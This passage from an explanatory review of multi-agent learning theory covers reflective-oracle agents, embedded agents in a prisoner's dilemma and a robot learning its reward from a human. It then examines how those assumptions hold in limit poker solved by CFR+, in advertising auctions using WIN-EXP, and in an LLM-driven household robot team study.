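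The agents may still have false beliefs about histories that never occur, and might respond badly if one did. Leike and colleagues consider this unavoidable, because an agent can't learn about parts of an unknown environment that it never interacts with. Agents that have fallen into traps can also satisfy the theorem, as with other forms of asymptotic optimality.

#### The cost

The oracle is not computable, but Leike and colleagues prove that one version of it is "limit computable". A program can produce guesses that converge to the oracle's answers, although nobody can tell how close the current guess is. At stage k, their program assigns answers to the first k possible questions, rounded to multiples of 2⁻ᵏ. It runs the programs the questions are about for k steps to check for contradictions, and backtracks if its earlier answers can't be extended. At stage 10 there are already about 10³⁰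 possible sets of answers, and ten questions are far too few to describe play in a real game.

The theorems also give no rate of convergence or sample complexity bound. An agent that follows them will almost certainly be playing well at some point, but no number of steps or episodes is known to be enough.

Finally, all the agents must use the same oracle. Wyeth and colleagues find this assumption hard to justify in the real world, though they tentatively suggest that it may suit members of a common culture or parts of a single mind. Requiring a shared oracle brings back some of the coordination that critics had found in Kalai and Lehrer's theorem. The agents no longer need beliefs suited to their particular opponents, but they must all use the same way to resolve every case in which they reason about each other in circles.

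### Agents that predict their own actions

Agents that are uncertain about their own future policy can use the same class. Wyeth and colleagues apply it to Self-AIXI, a proposed agent that doesn't plan ahead. Self-AIXI models both its environment and its own behaviour, and chooses the action with the highest expected reward if it afterwards behaves as its self-model predicts. Earlier work suggested that such an agent eventually does as well as one that plans, if its self-model includes its actual policy among the possibilities. With a reflective oracle, this assumption can hold. The earlier argument also needs a technical condition about the agent's behaviour off the path of play, and nobody has yet shown that any combination of policies and environments satisfies it.

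The agents in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* use a single model to predict what they will observe and what they will do. Each agent considers many possible "universes", which include the agent itself, and learns which one it is in. Its choice can therefore be evidence about what other agents will choose, particularly if they resemble it.

Suppose two such agents play a prisoner's dilemma. Each earns 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it earns 5 and the other earns 0. Let s be the probability an agent assigns to the other making the same choice it does. The agent then expects 3s from cooperating and s + 5(1 − s) from defecting, so it prefers to cooperate if s is above 5/7. If the other agent is an exact copy, s is 1. These agents follow evidential decision theory, which means they choose the action that would be the best news about the world. In a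 Nash equilibrium of a single round, both agents defect, because each takes the other's choice as given.

The paper defines a new equilibrium for such agents, called a subjective embedded equilibrium, in which each agent's policy is a best response to its own beliefs about the universe, including how its choices are related to those of others. If the agents have a grain of truth, their play converges to an approximate subjective embedded equilibrium, which may not be close to a Nash equilibrium. The paper also defines an objective version, in which the agents take their true similarities into account.

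False beliefs can also last here. If an agent always cooperates, it never sees what the other would do if it defected, so it can test only part of its belief that they act alike. Suppose two agents that aren't copies each believe that the other will match its choice. Both cooperate, see what they expected, and earn 3. Either might have earned 5 by defecting. Their mistake leaves both better off than if they had known the truth and defected.

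The prior can favour such beliefs before the agents have any evidence. The paper's most general agents give more weight to universes with shorter descriptions, and a universe with similar agents has a shorter description than one with dissimilar agents. Whether this helps an embedded agent depends on whether the agents it meets are as similar to it as its prior suggests.

### A robot that learns its reward from a human

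An agent may also know its own actions perfectly but depend on someone else to learn how much reward they earn. Suppose A is a robot at the vault with the account it cannot read. Its owner wants to maximise the same reward and can read the account, so only the owner sees the reward. The robot has a prior over possible reward functions that includes the true one. If it knew which function was right, it could calculate its reward from its own history. Until it knows, it maximises its expected reward under its current beliefs.

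The convergence theorem for asymptotically optimal agents doesn't directly cover this case, because it can only show that the robot eventually does well according to its beliefs about the reward, which may be wrong. Two further assumptions address this. The human must be asymptotically optimal, and the robot must be teachable. Teachability means that if the robot misjudges the value of any policy by more than ε infinitely often, the human also falls short of its own best value by more than ε infinitely often, so the human could earn more by correcting the robot.

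An asymptotically optimal human eventually stops falling short of optimal play, so by teachability the robot's errors must disappear. Because the robot uses Thompson sampling, it learns to do well according to its beliefs. Those beliefs now give the right values, so the probability that human and robot both play ε-best responses goes to 1.

The first step needs more care, because asymptotic optimality in mean allows the human to make serious mistakes infinitely often, provided they become rare enough. For example, if the human makes a mistake in round t with probability 1/t, independently of other rounds, its expected shortfall goes to zero, but the mistakes will almost certainly never stop. The step works if the human's mistakes eventually end, or if one restates teachability in terms of probabilities.

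Teachability is a strong assumption because it requires a human who cares enough about the future to teach. Suppose B always pushes, the world is good, and the robot keeps waiting. If teaching the robot what the vault is worth lowers the owner's payoff by 1, and the robot pushes from the next round on, the owner gains 0.4 in every later round. Teaching is then worthwhile only if the owner's discount factor is above 5/7.

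The assumption also covers policies that nobody has reason to follow. In the bad world, the robot might believe that pushing is worth 0.3 when it is worth 0.1. It waits either way, so the owner gains nothing by correcting the error, and teachability fails even though the robot behaves perfectly.

The requirement that the owner be asymptotically optimal is awkward too, since one reason to build such a robot is that it might be more capable than its owner. The robot has no special incentive to find out what the owner wants, because it maximises its expected reward under its current beliefs. They can also reach a poor equilibrium. If the owner takes B's place at the door and shares A's reward, it is a Nash equilibrium for both to wait, which earns 0.4 a round, even if both know that pushing together would earn 0.8.

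## How far the assumptions hold in poker, auctions and robot teams

Agents in poker, auctions and robot teams each lack something different that the theorems assume. A poker player knows what every hand pays but can explore only a tiny part of the game. An advertiser may find out what a click is worth only after winning one. A household robot may be able to carry a lamp to a table but need a person to switch it on.

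### Poker

Heads-up limit Texas hold'em is a two-player form of poker with fixed bet sizes and a limited number of raises. Each player has two private cards, and up to five shared cards appear over four betting rounds. The rules determine how many chips each player wins, so a player knows its reward function before the first hand and sees its winnings after every hand. It doesn't always learn what a different action would have earned. For example, a player who folds knows what it has lost but usually not whether it would have won.

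The player also doesn't know the full state, because the opponent's cards are hidden. It knows only its own cards, and the shared cards and betting so far, as *NashPG* (2025) explains for the no-limit version. *Heads-up Limit Hold’em Poker is Solved* (Bowling, Burch and colleagues) counts 3.16 × 10¹⁷ states but only 3.19 × 10¹⁴ decision points, which are situations that a player can tell apart. That is about 990 states per decision point, which matches the number of two-card hands that an opponent could hold in the last betting round, when the player can't see 45 of the cards.

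*Measuring the Size of Large No-Limit Poker Games* (2013) counts decision points by combining the cards a player might see with the possible betting sequences. In the last round, the private and shared cards alone have about 56 billion combinations, and each can occur with thousands of betting sequences.

No human could see every decision point in this poker game. Bowling and colleagues imagine someone who plays 200 games an hour, 12 hours a day, for 70 years, or about 61 million games. Even if every game included ten decision points new to the player, that person would see fewer than two in a million of all those possible.

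#### Playing both sides

Bowling and colleagues solved the game, to a very close approximation, with a program that plays against itself. Its method, counterfactual regret minimisation, works as follows:

1. At each decision point, the program calculates how much more or less each action would have earned than its current strategy. It weights the difference by the probability that the cards and the opponent's actions lead there, as if the player itself had always tried to get there.
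2. It adds the result to a running total for that action, called the action's regret.
3. In the next round of calculations, it chooses among the actions with positive regret, with probabilities in proportion to their regrets.

If raising has a regret of 3, calling 1 and folding −2, the program raises 75% of the time, calls 25% of the time and never folds. CFR+, the version that solved the game, replaces negative totals with zero. Folding would then come back into use after one good result, without first having to make up for its earlier losses.

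Because the game is zero-sum, if neither player could have earned more than ε extra per game with a single fixed strategy, then the players' average strategies form an approximate equilibrium, in which neither can gain more than 2ε by deviating.

CFR+ avoids the exploration problem because one program controls both players and knows the probabilities of the cards, so it doesn't have to learn any transition probabilities from experience. A player learning against a human who always folded at once would never get to practise the last betting round. CFR+ still covers that round because it goes through the whole game in each iteration, including decision points that good players would never reach.

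Even with equivalent hands treated as the same, such as those that differ only in their suits, the game had 1.38 × 10¹³ decision points. The program went through them 1,579 times in 68.5 days, on 200 computers with 24 processor cores each. Against the resulting strategy, the best possible opponent would gain an average of only 0.000986 big blinds (the unit of stakes) per game. Even 61 million games would be too few to distinguish that advantage from luck. Bowling and colleagues calculated this bound on an opponent's gain from the complete game, so unlike a PAC guarantee, it cannot fail because of unlucky data.

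#### Larger games

Covering every decision point soon becomes impractical, even for a computer. According to *Regret Minimization in Non-Zero-Sum Games* (2013), three-player limit hold'em has about 5 × 10¹⁷ decision points, and the same approach would need hundreds of petabytes of memory. The paper therefore groups similar hands, but the method's guarantees apply only to the simplified game.

A program can also generalise from one decision point to another. *Deep Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (2018) uses a neural network with 98,948 parameters for a game with over a billion decision points, so the network can't store a separate strategy for each.

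*Solving zero-sum extensive-form games with arbitrary payoff uncertainty models* (2019) notes that two-player poker without a betting limit has more than 10¹⁶⁰ decision points, and that programs have still beaten professionals at it. An agent therefore doesn't need to visit every decision point to play very well, although beating professionals doesn't show how close its strategy is to equilibrium.

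### Auctions

Most auction theory and some learning algorithms assume that bidders know what an item is worth to them. In *Strategically-Robust Learning Algorithms for Bidding in First-Price Auctions* (2024), for example, the bidder sees its value in each round before it bids.

Feng, Podimata and Syrgkanis (2017), in *Learning to Bid Without Knowing your Value*, consider it unrealistic to assume that bidders in online advertising know their own value. An advertiser bids for a place next to search results and pays when someone clicks on its advertisement. Only after a click can it observe what the click was worth, for example by seeing whether the visitor bought something. To learn the value, it has to bid high enough to win, and it may then pay too much.

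#### What the bidder sees

In each auction t, the bidder chooses a bid b from a finite list. Let xₜ(b) be the probability that this bid wins a click, pₜ(b) the price of the click and vₜ its value. All three can change from one auction to the next. The bidder's expected reward is

uₜ(b) = (vₜ − pₜ(b)) · xₜ(b)

The bidder knows none of these quantities before it bids. Afterwards, it learns the probability of a click and the price for every bid it could have made, but it learns vₜ only if it got a click. The assumption that it learns about bids it didn't make is realistic, because the large search engines offer advertisers simulators that estimate these probabilities and prices.

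The bidder always knows its own reward, since without a click it pays nothing and earns nothing. But it doesn't know its reward function in advance, and when it doesn't get a click, it can't calculate what a higher bid would have earned.

#### The algorithm

Feng and colleagues call their algorithm WIN-EXP. It gives each bid a probability, initially the same for all of them, and draws its next bid at random. After the auction, it uses the result to estimate the reward of *every* bid, including those it didn't make. Let W be the probability of a click under its current mixture of bids. The estimate for bid b is

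- (vₜ − pₜ(b) − 1) · xₜ(b) / W after a click
- −(1 − xₜ(b)) / (1 − W) if there was no click

The algorithm multiplies each bid's probability by e^(η × estimate), where η is a small step size, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1.

Suppose the bidder chooses between 0.2 and 0.6 with equal probability and pays its bid when it gets a click. The low bid gets a click 10% of the time and the high bid 50%, so W is 0.3. If a click is worth 0.8, the expected rewards are 0.06 and 0.10, so the high bid is better. The estimates are as follows.

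| Bid | Estimate after a click | Estimate without a click | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −0.13 | −1.29 | −0.94 |
| 0.6 | −1.33 | −0.71 | −0.90 |

A click favours the low bid, which would have cost less, and the absence of a click favours the high bid. On average, each bid's estimate is exactly 1 below its true expected reward. This gap is the same for every bid, so it doesn't affect the comparison, and the algorithm gradually shifts towards the better bid.

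#### The regret bound

Over T auctions, the bidder's expected regret against the best fixed bid in hindsight is at most

4 · √( T · ln(number of bids) )

An ordinary algorithm that learns only about the bid it made has regret on the order of √(T × number of bids). It bases its estimate for each bid on the few auctions in which it made that bid, so its estimates vary more as the number of possible bids grows. WIN-EXP learns about all bids from every auction. The average of xₜ(b)/W over its current mixture of bids is always 1, which limits the variation in its estimates however many bids there are.

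With a million auctions and 100 possible bids, WIN-EXP's regret bound is about 8,600, while the ordinary rate, ignoring its constant factor, gives 10,000. The advantage is clear with 10,000 possible bids, where the figures are about 12,100 and 100,000. Feng and colleagues call not knowing one's value a "benign" form of incomplete information, because the rate is almost as good as if the bidder learned the value after every auction. Regret grows like √T, as in the easy class of partial monitoring problems.

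The bidder doesn't need full coverage either. If its rivals always bid too high for it to win, it never learns what a click is worth. It still has no external regret, because no fixed bid would have earned anything.

Feng and colleagues tested WIN-EXP in a simulated search auction with 20 bidders and three advertising places. It had lower regret than EXP3, an ordinary algorithm of the kind described above, against rivals that bid at random and against groups that included four learners. It also did better on average when the simulator's click probabilities contained errors. In another test, the bidder saw only the click probability and price for its own bid and estimated the rest by regression. WIN-EXP still beat EXP3, so it may not need full information from the search engine in practice, although the theorem assumes it.

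The best fixed bid is also a weak benchmark if the bidder knows something about each item. *No-Regret Learning in Partially-Informed Auctions* (2022) studies a buyer who sees partial information about an item and a posted price, and compares the buyer's performance with that of the best purchase policy instead of the best fixed bid.

### Robot teams

Szlatincsán, Ziliotto and colleagues (2026), in *Observe, Share, or Predict?*, studied a simulated robot and a simulated human who do household tasks together, such as moving plates to the kitchen. Each plans its actions with its own copy of the same large language model. They know the rooms and furniture from the start but have to find the objects. Each sees only what is in its field of view, and they can't send each other messages.

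The study varied three conditions:

- Observing: when the agents are in the same room, each sees what the other is doing, such as picking up an apple, and which objects the other currently sees.
- Sharing: when they are in the same room, they pool everything they know about where objects are and what condition they are in.
- Predicting: each agent has to predict its partner's next action before it chooses its own.

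Szlatincsán and colleagues ran all eight combinations with four language models on 1,000 tasks. The table shows the results for DeepSeek V3.2, which had the highest success rate. Unnecessary work is the share of all actions that were unneeded rearrangements. The first three columns of results are for runs without prediction.

| Information | Success | Simulation steps | Unnecessary work | Success with prediction |
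|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 82.3% | 3,857 | 38.2% | 75.2% |
| Observing | 83.6% | 3,112 | 28.1% | 78.4% |
| Sharing | 82.2% | 2,951 | 34.8% | 75.6% |
| Both | 82.4% | 2,794 | 27.5% | 80.0% |

Observing the partner reduced unnecessary work for all four models. Sharing alone reduced the time taken by two of them, DeepSeek by 23% and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite by 25%, but hardly changed their success rates. Each combination was run only once, and the success rates have a standard error of 1.2 to 1.6 percentage points, so the small differences in success without prediction may be due to chance.

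Sharing alone lowered the success rate of the smallest model, Llama-3.1-8B, from 60.9% to 54.3% and raised its unnecessary work from 62.3% to 69.6%. Szlatincsán and colleagues suggest that the model couldn't tell which newly reported objects its partner was already dealing with, but they didn't test this explanation directly. With both kinds of information, the model's success rate was 62.3%.

Requiring agents to predict their partner's next action lowered success in 15 of 16 comparisons, by 2.1 to 7.1 points. Even the most accurate model predicted the type of action correctly only about 35% of the time. An agent that wrongly expects its partner to do a job may leave that job undone.

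#### What full observability changed

In another test with the two Llama models, both agents always knew the location and condition of every object. The results changed when the agents did not observe or predict.

| Model | Measure | Own view only | All objects known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Success | 60.9% | 64.7% |
| | Simulation steps | 4,214 | 2,383 |
| | Unnecessary work | 62.3% | 60.0% |
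| Llama-3.1-70B | Success | 76.0% | 76.9% |
| | Simulation steps | 3,056 | 1,742 |
| | Unnecessary work | 39.4% | 35.6% |

Both models needed 43% fewer steps because they no longer had to search. Most of the unnecessary work remained, so missing information about objects can't have been its main cause. The agents apparently still chose the same jobs independently. Prediction lowered success in all four comparisons here too, but the larger model lost only 1.6 points without observing and 0.6 points with it. A more capable model that knows where everything is may therefore lose little by predicting.

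Full observability doesn't change what each agent can do. Only the human can clean, fill or pour things and switch devices on or off. If a lamp is off, no policy lets the robot turn it on alone, just as A can't open the vault without B. The human-only jobs often come last because someone has to move the object first. The human usually kept working after the robot had finished. When all objects were known, this pattern was much weaker for the larger Llama model and reversed for the smaller one.

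The study provides no evidence about sample complexity, because the agents receive their task in words and don't learn from rewards. The researchers measure the success rate, but it isn't included in the agents' instructions or observations. The simulator also recognises objects and carries out movements for the agents, whereas a real robot would have to do both itself. A real person might also behave differently from a language model.

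### Where each assumption fails

| Question | Poker | Advertising auction | Robot team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the agent see its rewards? | Yes | Yes | No, it receives none |
| Does it know its reward function? | Yes | No, it learns a click's value only after getting one | It has a description of the task |
| Can it reach every state? | Not in a lifetime of play | Only if it can outbid its rivals | Not without the human |
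| Does it know the state? | Except for the opponent's cards | Not before it bids | Only what it has seen or learned from its partner |
| Who controls access? | Both players, or one program in self-play | The rivals and the people who click | Both agents |

Self-information is complete in poker, but even the hypothetical lifelong player would need more than 500,000 lifetimes to see every decision point once. In the auction, the bidder lacks part of its self-information, but this raises the regret bound by no more than a constant factor if the bidder sees the click probabilities and prices for all bids. The robot team's main measured slowdown comes from not knowing where objects are, which makes tasks take about 75% longer for the two Llama models. The robot's coverage is also incomplete because only the human can take five of the types of action, but no run gave the robot those actions, so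 the study doesn't show how that restriction affects performance.
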